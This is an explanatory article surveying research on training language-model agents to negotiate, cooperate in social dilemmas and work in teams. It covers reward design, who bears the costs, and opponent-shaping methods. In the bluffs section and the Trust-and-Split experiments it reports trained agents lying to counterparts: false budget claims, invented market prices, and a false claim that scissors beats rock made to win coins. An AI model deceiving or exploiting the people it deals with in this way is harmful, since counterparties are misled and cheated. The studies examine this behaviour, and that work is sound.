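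The buyer had at most six turns, and in each it wrote private reasoning, a message and a formal action such as an offer. At each training step it negotiated for 64 products, eight times each. The algorithm compared each product's eight results and made the buyer's behaviour in the better ones more likely. Liu and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so nothing in the training kept the buyer close to its original style or to human bargaining.

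Over 60 steps, the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. **Lower openings (steps 0–12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its rewards rose.
2. **Deadlock (steps 12–20).** Its openings became so low that sellers often walked away. The rate of agreement reached its lowest point, and the average reward stalled.
3. **Concession (steps 20–30).** The buyer raised its opening offers a little, and agreements recovered.
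4. **Low openings that work (steps 30–60).** It lowered its openings again, but this time about 90% of negotiations that could end in a deal did so.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to growing skill at persuasion. The buyer may also have learned which sequence of prices this particular seller would accept. They did not repeat the same offers with neutral wording, which they would have to do to tell the two explanations apart.

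The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, then a frontier OpenAI model, which had the same instructions but no training on the task. For the last three rows, Liu and colleagues told the original seller to plead desperately, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer.

| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 as buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 as buyer: deals |
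|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller, new products | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 0.38 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 0.23 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 0.03 | 7% |

Before training, the same buyer earned 0.01 against the ordinary seller and offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations. After training, it almost never went over budget. The table uses the rewards in the paper's appendix. The main text gives GPT-5.4 lower rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers, but the trained buyer leads on either set of figures. The result against GPT-5.4 is the best evidence that the buyer learned something general, because the three hostile sellers used the same model it had trained with.

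### What walking away is worth

A points table sets the value of each deal, but the designer must still decide the value of no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters bargained over a single price as buyer or seller. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The reward included up to 1 point for the model's own share of the available gain and up to 1.5 points for correct formatting and consistent offers.

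Imitation made the models tougher negotiators. The 8-billion-parameter seller's share of each completed deal with GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. But the models reached fewer deals in six of the eight combinations of model size, role and opponent, and the 14-billion-parameter seller's rate of agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The 14-billion-parameter seller's rate of agreement rose to 99.0%, and its share of each deal returned to 40.2%, almost the same as before imitation.

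Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave the model no credit for a share of the gain when it walked away, even if walking away was right. Selling at a loss also earned zero, so the reward did not distinguish between the two. When no price could benefit both sides, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss in 6.5% of its negotiations with another OpenAI model, o3-mini, up from 4.0% before any training.

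Their explanation works for the 14-billion-parameter seller but not for the 8-billion-parameter buyer. After imitation, the seller closed about half of its negotiations and took at most 68% of the gain in those, or no more than 34% overall. After reinforcement learning, it closed nearly all of them and took 40.2%, or about 40% overall, so the softer policy earned more. The buyer, after imitation, closed 69.8% of its deals with GPT-4.1 at a share of 40.8%, or 28% overall. Reinforcement learning cut its share to 20.4%, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every deal.

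Liu and colleagues also gave a reward of zero when no deal was reached, and their buyer became tougher, so a zero reward for walking away doesn't by itself make an agent soft. Their training differed in several ways that could matter: a weaker counterpart, a penalty of −1 for offers above the budget, no points for good formatting, and no drift penalty.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) instead penalized failure by giving sellers −0.3 if the talks ended without a deal, which was less than they received for even the worst possible contract. Such a penalty can change which policy earns the higher average reward. For example, a tough policy that takes 90% of the gain in 60% of negotiations would average 0.54 if no deal counts as zero, against 0.52 for a mild policy that takes 55% in 95% of them. If no deal counts as −0.3, the mild policy would do better,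 averaging 0.51 against 0.42. The right value for no deal depends on the principal's alternatives, such as waiting for another buyer, which can't be determined from the deal itself.

### Who paid for the gains

Liu and colleagues' buyer took 84% of the gain in each completed deal against the seller from its training, while GPT-5.4 took 44%. Both buyers closed about 92% of negotiations. The training therefore reduced the seller's share of the gain from 56% to 16% without creating any additional gain for the two sides to share.

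With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the two sides' combined gain was smaller when the trained model was the buyer than when GPT-5.4 was. If the reported rewards are averages over all negotiations, the GPT-5.4 buyer got about 18% of the available gain and the seller about 73%, with 9% lost to failed talks. The trained buyer got about 41% and the seller about 34%, with 25% lost. The buyer's principal would prefer the trained buyer, but a rater who added up both sides' gains would prefer the untrained GPT-5.4.

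*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes SocialRL, a Microsoft training method. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, a job interview and meeting scheduling. The model's average score on these tasks rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the level of GPT-5.2 (0.613) but below GPT-5.5 (0.708). Only the agent's own result counted. In Marketplace, where it bought goods, its average share of the gain rose from 0.174 to 0.838, which leaves the seller at most 0.162. Hua and colleagues do not report the counterparts' results.

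Their reward for Deal or No Deal uses fairness only as a reference point. For each game, they calculate the most points the agent could get from an efficient split in which neither player would rather have the other's items. The reward rises fastest around that level and flattens above it. If the fair level is 50% of the points, going from 50% to 70% adds 0.27 to the reward, while going from 80% to 100% adds only 0.13. The agent therefore has less reason to risk losing a deal over the last few points, but it never earns a higher reward by leaving them to the other player.

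Training made agreement more likely in Deal or No Deal but less likely in scheduling. In Deal or No Deal, reinforcement learning reduced failed talks from 4.5% after training on examples to 0.5%. In scheduling, the trained agent arranged a meeting in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a version that had not trained on calendars. It got its principal's favourite available time in 38% of cases, up from 16%. The person asking for the meeting had opposite preferences, so that person presumably got both fewer meetings and less preferred times.

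Tabacof and Joglekar did measure the other side's result. They trained sellers with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. These contracts allow trades like Ann and Ben's, because a term that matters little to the seller may matter a lot to the buyer. The reward counted only the seller's utility, which ranged from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best. They tested each version in 1,152 negotiations with two models it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

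With small training steps, larger models gained more. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 0.001, 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078, counting each failed negotiation as −0.3. Steps three times as large helped the two smallest models most and raised the 4.5-billion-parameter seller's gain to 0.089. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different design from the larger ones, so the pattern may not be due to size alone. After training, the 12-billion-parameter model outscored both frontier models as a seller, but it had already scored as well as they did before training.

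For the two larger sellers, the source of the gain depended on the size of the training steps. With small steps, the buyer's losses were 88% and 93% of the seller's gains, and joint welfare, the sum of both sides' utilities, did not measurably change. With larger steps, the buyer's losses were only 55% and 48% of the seller's gains, and joint welfare rose by 0.035 and 0.042. These comparisons cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training, at least 969 of the 1,152. A selfish reward can thus produce some joint value when there are several terms to trade, but the buyers still lost, and nothing in the reward favoured runs that left them better off.

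### Bluffs and invented prices

Liu and colleagues print two negotiations over a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then said its maximum was $56 and paid that. The trained buyer opened at $10 and said its budget was tight, closely following an example in its instructions. It then offered $25 and finally $30, falsely saying it could "go no higher" when its budget allowed another $26. The seller accepted, and the reward for the deal was 0.79.

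People who haggle often say such things, and many sellers would discount them. But the buyer learned from price alone, so a false statement that lowered the price raised its reward. The seller could neither check the statement nor remember it the next time. Liu and colleagues present the line as skilful persuasion and do not count how often the buyer's statements were untrue.

Hua and colleagues found a more serious kind of falsehood, invented claims about the market. A seller may dismiss a claim about the buyer's limit but take a claim about the market as fact. In their task based on Craigslist advertisements, 3.7% of the untrained buyer's messages referred to market prices or similar items. After the buyer had trained on examples of good bargaining, 29.6% did. It had no information about other prices, so it had made some of these claims up. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. The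 buyer learned the habit from the examples, and the reward in the reinforcement learning that followed had no term for truthfulness that could have removed it. That later stage mainly made the buyer firmer. Phrases such as "final offer" rose from 3% of messages before training to 23%, while about half of the messages remained polite.

Deal or No Deal gave the opposite result. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 look for messages in which a player misstated its values, claimed impossible items or contradicted an agreement. With training, such messages fell from 27% to 6% in the own-points games and from 24% to 4% in the joint-points games. Lewis and colleagues had found more lying after self-play in their original experiment. The drop is weak evidence of honesty, because the count mixes lies with confusion that training was reducing anyway. It does show that a selfish reward need not produce lies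 when simple errors lose the most points.

The other two studies provide more evidence about pressure than about truthfulness. Bergemann and colleagues recommended pressure tactics in their instructions to every model, and they measured prices and agreements, not the accuracy of messages. In a tournament between untrained frontier models, they found that OpenAI's o3 could push other models into losses. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own cost in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Tabacof and Joglekar's two larger sellers, when trained with the larger steps, usually opened with a proposal that covered about 70% of the contract's terms. These openings were better for the seller than the deals that followed. Tabacof and Joglekar included such openings in their analysis of strategy but did not check whether the sellers' statements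 were true.

### An exact score needs a points table

The case for this kind of signal is strong where a points table exists. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned from about 31,000 complete negotiations without any human judgments, whereas NVIDIA needed thousands of raters to collect a similar number of comparisons. The score is also exact, so two people who disagree about whether a message was helpful can still agree that 55 is less than 65. And there is no reward model whose errors the agent could exploit.

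Scoring an agent on the value of the deal also discourages it from revealing its principal's limit, a mistake that raters of single messages may miss. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its limit or its budget. After training on results, almost none did, although nobody had labelled such messages as bad.

However, the score is exact only for the counterpart that produced it. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small seller with steps ten times the usual size, and its average score rose. It improved mostly against the GPT buyer, which is related to the models it had trained with, and much less against Claude. Over 90% of its messages also contained stray fragments of code. They conclude that a reward written as a formula is still a proxy, because an agent can learn the weaknesses of its training partners instead of learning to negotiate.

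Outside a simulation, there is no ready-made table of what each deal is worth to each side. Liu and colleagues' formula needs the seller's cost, which a real seller keeps secret. Bergemann and colleagues drew both sides' price limits at random from a range around each product's past prices. A real buyer may not know the most she would pay until she has seen the bicycle, and she may also care about its brakes, the delivery date and whether she can deal with the same shop again. If a table leaves these out, the agent will trade them away for a lower price and still score well, because the score comes from the same table.

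Liao and colleagues expect that real applications will need learned evaluators in place of a game's score. That would bring back the reward model, with its errors, and probably the raters too. The raters would judge results instead of replies, and would still have to decide whose results to count. All five studies decided this before training, when they set their formulas. None of the formulas has a term for outsiders, so a price of 55 for the bicycle earns 0.83 even if the bicycle is stolen.

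## Reinforcement learning where selfish rewards leave both sides worse off

In Deal or No Deal, a player who claims too much usually ends up with nothing. This may be why Liao and colleagues found little difference between rewarding a model for its own points and rewarding it for the joint total. Many interactions lack this penalty. For example, programs that collect training data for language models compete to download files from the same websites. Each gains by downloading faster, but in 2025 their combined traffic knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

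*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and studies three games with the same structure. It compares three training signals: the agent's own reward, the sum of both agents' rewards, and a formula called Advantage Alignment. The formula counts the counterpart's gain in favour of an action if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and against the action if it has gone badly.

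### Ten hats and ten books

In two of the games, the parties divide items by stating, at the same moment, how many of each they want. If the requests add up to no more than the supply, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise a program divides the items in proportion to the requests:

units received = supply × own request / (own request + counterpart's request)

Suppose A and B are dividing ten hats and ten books. A values each hat at 10 points and each book at 1, and B values them the other way round. If each asks only for the items it values highly, A gets the hats, B gets the books, and both score 100. If both ask for everything, each gets five hats and five books and scores 55. If only A asks for everything, it gets all the hats and half the books and scores 105, while B gets five books and scores 50. In the table, A's points come first.

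| | B asks for books only | B asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for hats only | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| A asks for everything | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

Whatever B does, A gains 5 points by asking for everything, and B loses 50. The same is true with the roles reversed. If both ask for everything, they get 55 each, instead of the 100 each they would get if neither did. Game theorists call a two-party social dilemma with this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

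Rewarding the sum of both parties' scores removes the dilemma. The total is 200 if both show restraint, 155 if one does, and 110 if neither does, so restraint adds at least 45 whatever the other party chooses. But if A is trained on the sum, it will keep asking for only the hats even when B always asks for everything. This maximizes A's reward because restraint gives B 50 more and A only 5 less. A's principal would probably object, since they receive 50 while B's principal receives 105.

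If the same two parties meet repeatedly, A can make its restraint conditional on B's. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, where A cooperates in the first round and then copies B's last move. Against tit-for-tat, B gains 5 points by being greedy once but loses 50 when A retaliates in the next round. Two tit-for-tat players get 100 points each in every round, and a tit-for-tat player facing a permanently greedy counterpart loses 5 points in the first round and nothing after that. A selfish agent therefore has good reason to play tit-for-tat, if it can learn the strategy through training.

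### The three games

Every game in the experiments lasts ten rounds. The simplest is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game, so Piche and colleagues left out its name and called the two actions A and B.

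Split No-Comm is the hats-and-books game with balls as a third item. In each round, every item is randomly worth either 1 or 10 to each player. The values add up to the same total for both players but differ on at least one item. Both players see all the values but can't send messages. Two restrained players would average 127.5 points each per round, and two greedy ones would average 82.5.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and both then state how many coins they want. The game reveals the hands afterward, so players can detect a lie before the next round. Their combined score is highest if they tell the truth and let the winner take all ten coins. Each then averages 50 points a round,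 since both win equally often. Two greedy players average 27.5. If only one player were greedy, that player would average 52.5 and the restrained player 25. These figures are half those for hats and books, so the dilemma is the same, except that the players take turns letting the other have the coins.

### Own reward ends in mutual greed

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own rewards in self-play. By the end, all of them played greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above the greedy score and fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing into greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play.

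The models lost their cooperative habits when each was trained on its own reward. Newer models also have such habits. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four frontier models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A developer can accidentally remove these habits by training an agent to do well for its principal against copies of itself.

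In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. A rater who judged only the messages would have found nothing wrong.

Lies appeared when the counterpart was a fixed model that could be fooled. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept growing. In some games it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and concluded that it should get the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In the published conversation, GPT-OSS-120B spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that the claim might be false. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, led to similar exploitation after about 150 steps. Both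 fixed models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and more reasoning might have protected them. Still, the Qwen model was smaller than GPT-OSS-120B and learned to exploit it from points alone.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the counterpart as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that drops this assumption. A LOLA agent predicts how its own behaviour will affect what the counterpart learns from the next games, and adjusts that behaviour to steer the counterpart's learning. In the notation of *LOQA* (2024), which presents a later method in the same family, an ordinary learner improves V(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given both agents' current parameters, while a LOLA agent improves V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the counterpart's next learning step.

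Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each maximized only its own reward. However, *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent assumes its counterpart is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

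Advantage Alignment achieves a similar effect using only the results of the games. An advantage is the difference between what an agent earned from a certain round onwards and what it could have expected to earn. Write a_t for A's advantage in round t and b_t for B's. Training on A's own reward makes an action more likely in proportion to a_t. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace a_t with

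a_t + β × γ × b_t × (γ × a_(t−1) + γ² × a_(t−2) + …)

The bracket adds up A's past advantages. Since γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more. The constant β sets the strength of the whole extra term, so with β = 0 only A's own reward counts.

For Split No-Comm, Piche and colleagues set β to 1 and γ to 0.9, and divided all points by 100. Suppose that in the second round A asks only for hats, which gives A an advantage of −0.05 and B an advantage of 0.5. If the first round went well for A and its advantage was 0.5, the bracket is 0.45 and the extra term is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The total is 0.15, so training makes restraint more likely in this situation. If B was greedy in the first round and A's advantage was −0.5, the extra term is −0.20 and the total is −0.25, so training makes restraint less likely. The agent can learn both responses because it sees what happened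 in earlier rounds.

The formula gives B's welfare a positive or negative weight, but Duque and colleagues derive it from a selfish goal. They assume that B also tries to maximise its own reward, and that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value of the action to B). A can then influence B by changing how much reward B's actions bring. The extra term estimates how this influence will affect A's own reward. If the recent past has been good for A, A benefits from letting B do well too, so that B keeps acting the same way.

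Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at an equilibrium, so it won't disturb agents that have reached one. But two agents that always act greedily are also at an equilibrium, so the term won't move them away from it.

### Adapting it to language models

Developers often train a separate network to predict the expected reward, but such networks have worked poorly with language models. With these models, developers usually sample several replies to the same prompt and compare their rewards instead. In a ten-round game, that would mean sampling new continuations at every point in every conversation, which would take too much compute.

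Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games from the same random seed, so that the item values or hands are identical in all of them. An agent's advantage in a round is its discounted reward from then on, minus its average discounted reward from the same round on in the other games of the group. If an agent's discounted rewards from a certain round on are 400, 300, 250 and 200 points in four games, its advantage in the best game is 400 minus the other three games' average of 250, or 150. The agent therefore gets no credit for a lucky hand. The comparison becomes rougher as the game goes on, because the players in each game will have done different things by then.

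They also keep a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In half of the training games, the agent plays against one of these instead of its current self, which stops it from adapting too narrowly to its own latest behavior. Each version is a small set of added weights on top of the same language model, so storing many of them takes little space.

### Agents that cooperate conditionally

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times with each signal. The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split, where two perfectly cooperative players would get 50 each.

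| Agent trained on | Counterpart trained on | Agent's points | Counterpart's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

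The summed reward works best if both sides have trained on it, as they could if one developer controlled both agents. An agent trained on it does worse against a greedy counterpart than a greedy agent would. The Advantage Alignment agents lost only about one point against a greedy counterpart, and with each other they earned one and a half times as much as the greedy pairs.

Two of the eight runs, in which the agents ended up greedy, lowered their average with each other. If those pairs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. Split No-Comm also had two greedy runs out of eight, and its overall average was 109.8, or 86% of the maximum. Piche and colleagues trace the bad runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which damaged the model's language. A developer could identify these runs by their rewards and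 discard them.

Conditional cooperation did not make the agents fair. When the counterpart cooperated unconditionally in Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents got 134 points and the counterpart got 102.7. This follows from the signal, which favours B's welfare only as a way to influence B, and a counterpart that always cooperates doesn't need to be influenced.

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them to maximize only their own reward. The new agents learned to cooperate, because greed led to retaliation and didn't increase their reward. This matters for anyone who must deal with other companies' agents, because it means one well-trained party can make cooperation the selfish choice for the other. In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's counterpart was rewarded for learning to lie because GPT-OSS-120B was agreeable.

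Telling a model to play tit-for-tat would take far fewer resources than training it. The instruction worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games. A stronger model might well follow it, and then games this simple would not require special training.

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, with three runs each. Without the extra term, agents became greedy in every game, even with the buffer. Removing the buffer had the largest effect in Split No-Comm, where the average fell from 111 to 83. Removing the comparison within groups had the largest effect in Trust-and-Split, where the average fell from 41 to 27.

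In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original Advantage Alignment method with small networks for the Prisoner's Dilemma and could not reproduce the published tit-for-tat result in any of six runs. They had to guess some details because Duque and colleagues had not released code for that experiment or reported its payoffs. The failure doesn't directly concern the language-model version, whose code is public, but together with that version's own failed runs, it suggests that the method is delicate.

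### Cooperation without seeing the other side's rewards

The formula contains B's advantages, so training requires B's rewards, which a real counterpart would usually keep secret. The finished agent can run without those rewards, but a developer who lacks them could not use the method to keep training it on real deals.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents only on their own rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate. When they trained only with another learner, or could see who they were facing, they ended in mutual defection.

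Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. An agent that meets many unknown counterparts learns to work out during a game how the current one behaves, and to adapt. A counterpart can then push that agent into cooperating on unfair terms by making this the agent's best option. When two agents push each other like this, both become more cooperative. The finding that own-reward training ends in mutual greed therefore depends on the training partners. Piche and colleagues' buffer didn't help by itself, perhaps because it contained only earlier versions of the same agent, which are much less varied than random strategies.

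*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that guesses its counterpart's rewards by imagining itself in the counterpart's place. The agent learns a cooperative policy, which adds the guess to its own reward, and a hostile one, which subtracts it. With only the cooperative policy, it earned 0.7 points a round in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an ordinary selfish learner earned 3.7. When the agent could switch to the hostile policy for a while after a bad result, the selfish learner began to cooperate, and the two together earned 5.99 of a possible 6. Two selfish learners had earned 2 between them. The guess works only if both sides want roughly the same thing, so in the hats-and-books game A would probably conclude, wrongly, that B wanted hats.

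Lee and colleagues trained a small network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match. Once trained, the network needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Two copies of the agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. But the agent exploited an ordinary learner, which by the end cooperated in 92.9% of rounds while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%.

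None of these three experiments used language models, but *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) did. Its agents also steered counterparts into cooperation and into outcomes that benefited only the agents doing the steering. An agent that can influence how others learn will cooperate with those that resist. How well it treats weaker learners depends on whether the training signal gives independent weight to their welfare.

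### Beyond two players and known payoffs

Piche and colleagues obtained cooperative agents only from Qwen-2.5. When they applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another open model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo, so the failure may be fixable.

The games also make reciprocity unusually easy. The same two players meet ten times, the points table is exact, and players discover every lie immediately. A buyer who deals with a seller once, and never learns what the goods cost, can't retaliate in time. Most real deals, however, need both sides' consent, so someone facing an outrageous demand can refuse, which the splitting rule doesn't allow. The results therefore apply better to shared resources such as websites, roads or fisheries than to ordinary sales.

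With more than two players, retaliation may hit the wrong player. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for any number of players, which multiplies A's past advantages by the sum of the other players' present advantages. A's past advantages reflect how well A has done, regardless of who was responsible, so if B cheats A, the extra term pushes A to hurt C as well.

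Duque and colleagues still got good results in one larger test, where seven agents harvest apples that only grow back if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of their best agent, playing alongside two exploiters, scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a selfish reference agent gets 1. None of the other methods averaged more than 0.94. The agents were small networks acting on a grid, and they didn't converse.

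Changing the game may be easier than changing the agents. If the hats-and-books game had a penalty of more than 5 points for asking for everything, a selfish agent would do better by asking for less, with no change to the training signal. But someone has to be able to detect the greedy request and impose the penalty, which is hard when the agents belong to different companies. *CoopEval* (2026) benchmarks mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents in social dilemmas.

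All three of Piche and colleagues' signals leave out outsiders, whom cooperation between the players can harm. If A and B are two sellers, each gains customers by undercutting the other, but both earn less when both do it, which is the same payoff pattern as for hats and books. A signal that teaches them restraint will teach them to keep prices high, so their customers will pay more.

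## Training a team of models on one shared reward

Agents that all work for the same principal have nothing to bargain over. A company might have one model plan a program, a second write it and a third check it, and reward all three if the program works. The difficulty is then credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to the result. (The same problem arises between the messages of a single conversation.)

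Suppose a team of two agents scores 10, but would have scored 8 without agent 1 and 3 without agent 2. Their marginal contributions are 2 and 7, yet a shared reward gives both 10. The shared reward is also noisy. If agent 2 has a bad run and the team scores only 5, training makes everything agent 1 did in that run less likely, even if agent 1 did its part well. Agent 2's luck averages out over many runs, so agent 1 still learns the right thing, but slowly. Agent 1's marginal contribution is a steadier signal. If the team would have scored 3 without agent 1 in the bad run, agent 1's contribution is still 2.

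The agents' marginal contributions, 2 and 7, add up to 9, not the team's score of 10. If an empty team scores 0, agent 1 adds 3 when it works alone but only 2 when agent 2 is already there. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the score of every possible group. The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Here it gives 2.5 to agent 1 and 7.5 to agent 2.

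### Two small models, one score

The simplest approach is to train every model on the joint score and accept the noise that comes from not identifying which model made an attempt succeed. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two models attempt each task together several times, then made both more likely to repeat what they did in the attempts with above-average joint scores.

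In the coding task, one model with 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function, and the two could not exchange messages. The reward depended on correct structure, valid syntax and the share of tests passed, with a bonus if the main function used the helper. The table gives the share of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that two programmers could sensibly divide.

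| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3-billion models, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two 3-billion models, trained together | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| The same, with error reports and a chance to revise | 68.4% | 75.0% |
| One 7-billion model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| One 7-billion model, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% |

Training greatly improved the pair's results. But the pair scored lower on HumanEval than a trained single model of similar total size, and scored higher only on problems chosen to suit the pair. The pair's best results also depended on error reports that the single model did not get.

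Liu and colleagues report a larger gain on a writing task. Two models summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. Their reward was based on the summaries' relative length, shared vocabulary and number of transition words. The trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, while a single model reached 36.7%. This is weaker evidence because the single model had not been trained on that reward, and a pair could score well with poor summaries.

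Later methods try to reduce noise in the training signal. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* proposes using critics, which are networks that predict the reward, because learning from sampled results alone takes too many samples. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups results by agent and by turn before comparing them. It reports that accuracy on planning tasks rose from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%, with smaller gains in coding and maths.

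### Learning to use a discussion

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained models to improve each other's answers. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After three turns, a majority vote decides the final answer. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The reward for an answer combines its own verifier score with the average score of all the models' later answers. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.2 gets a reward of 0.5 if the group averages 0.8 in the next and last turn. A model can therefore be rewarded for a wrong answer that helps the group find the right one.

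The main experiments used a model with 3.4 billion parameters. Untrained copies became less accurate on school maths problems as they talked, falling from 67.7% in the first turn to 64.0% in the third. Copies trained to discuss a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 67.7% to 72.0% on the same maths problems. Training made almost no difference when Park and colleagues tested models without any discussion, so the models had learned to use each other's answers, not just become better at the task. Stronger models may already use each other's answers without this training.

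When the researchers generated 12,800 discussions and trained the model to imitate the best 1,280, its accuracy in the third turn fell by 11 points. Imitation had worked in Deal or No Deal, but there the model mostly needed to learn the rules, and it played new games in every round.

Training only one member of a team may not be enough to get the team to collaborate. In a toy game, an agent that learned alongside a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even though the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Two agents that learned together collaborated much more.

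### Rewarding only the answer that users see

In some systems, several agents each propose an answer, and a program called a router shows the user one of them. Only that answer earns a reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that giving the reward to the agent that wrote the answer teaches agents to get their answers picked rather than to help the team.

In one example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is the team's average reward minus the average reward agent 2 would earn alone.

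| Who is right | Agent 1's average reward if only the picked agent earns it | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | −0.8 |

Whenever agent 2 is right, agent 1 earns 0.8 more than it contributes, because its answer replaces a correct one. If the router favours confident answers, training rewards agent 1 for sounding confident even on questions that agent 2 answers better.

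To correct this, every agent learns from the reward for the displayed answer, whoever wrote it, minus an estimate of what the team would have earned without that agent. The estimate doesn't depend on the agent's own answer, so subtracting it lowers the reward for all of the agent's possible answers by the same amount and leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The shared reward removes the bias, while the subtraction can at most reduce the noise.

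The estimate is hard to make because nobody grades the answers the router rejected. One version weights each graded answer by how rarely the router picks it. After training had made the router confident, this signal was 15 times as noisy as the plain shared reward.

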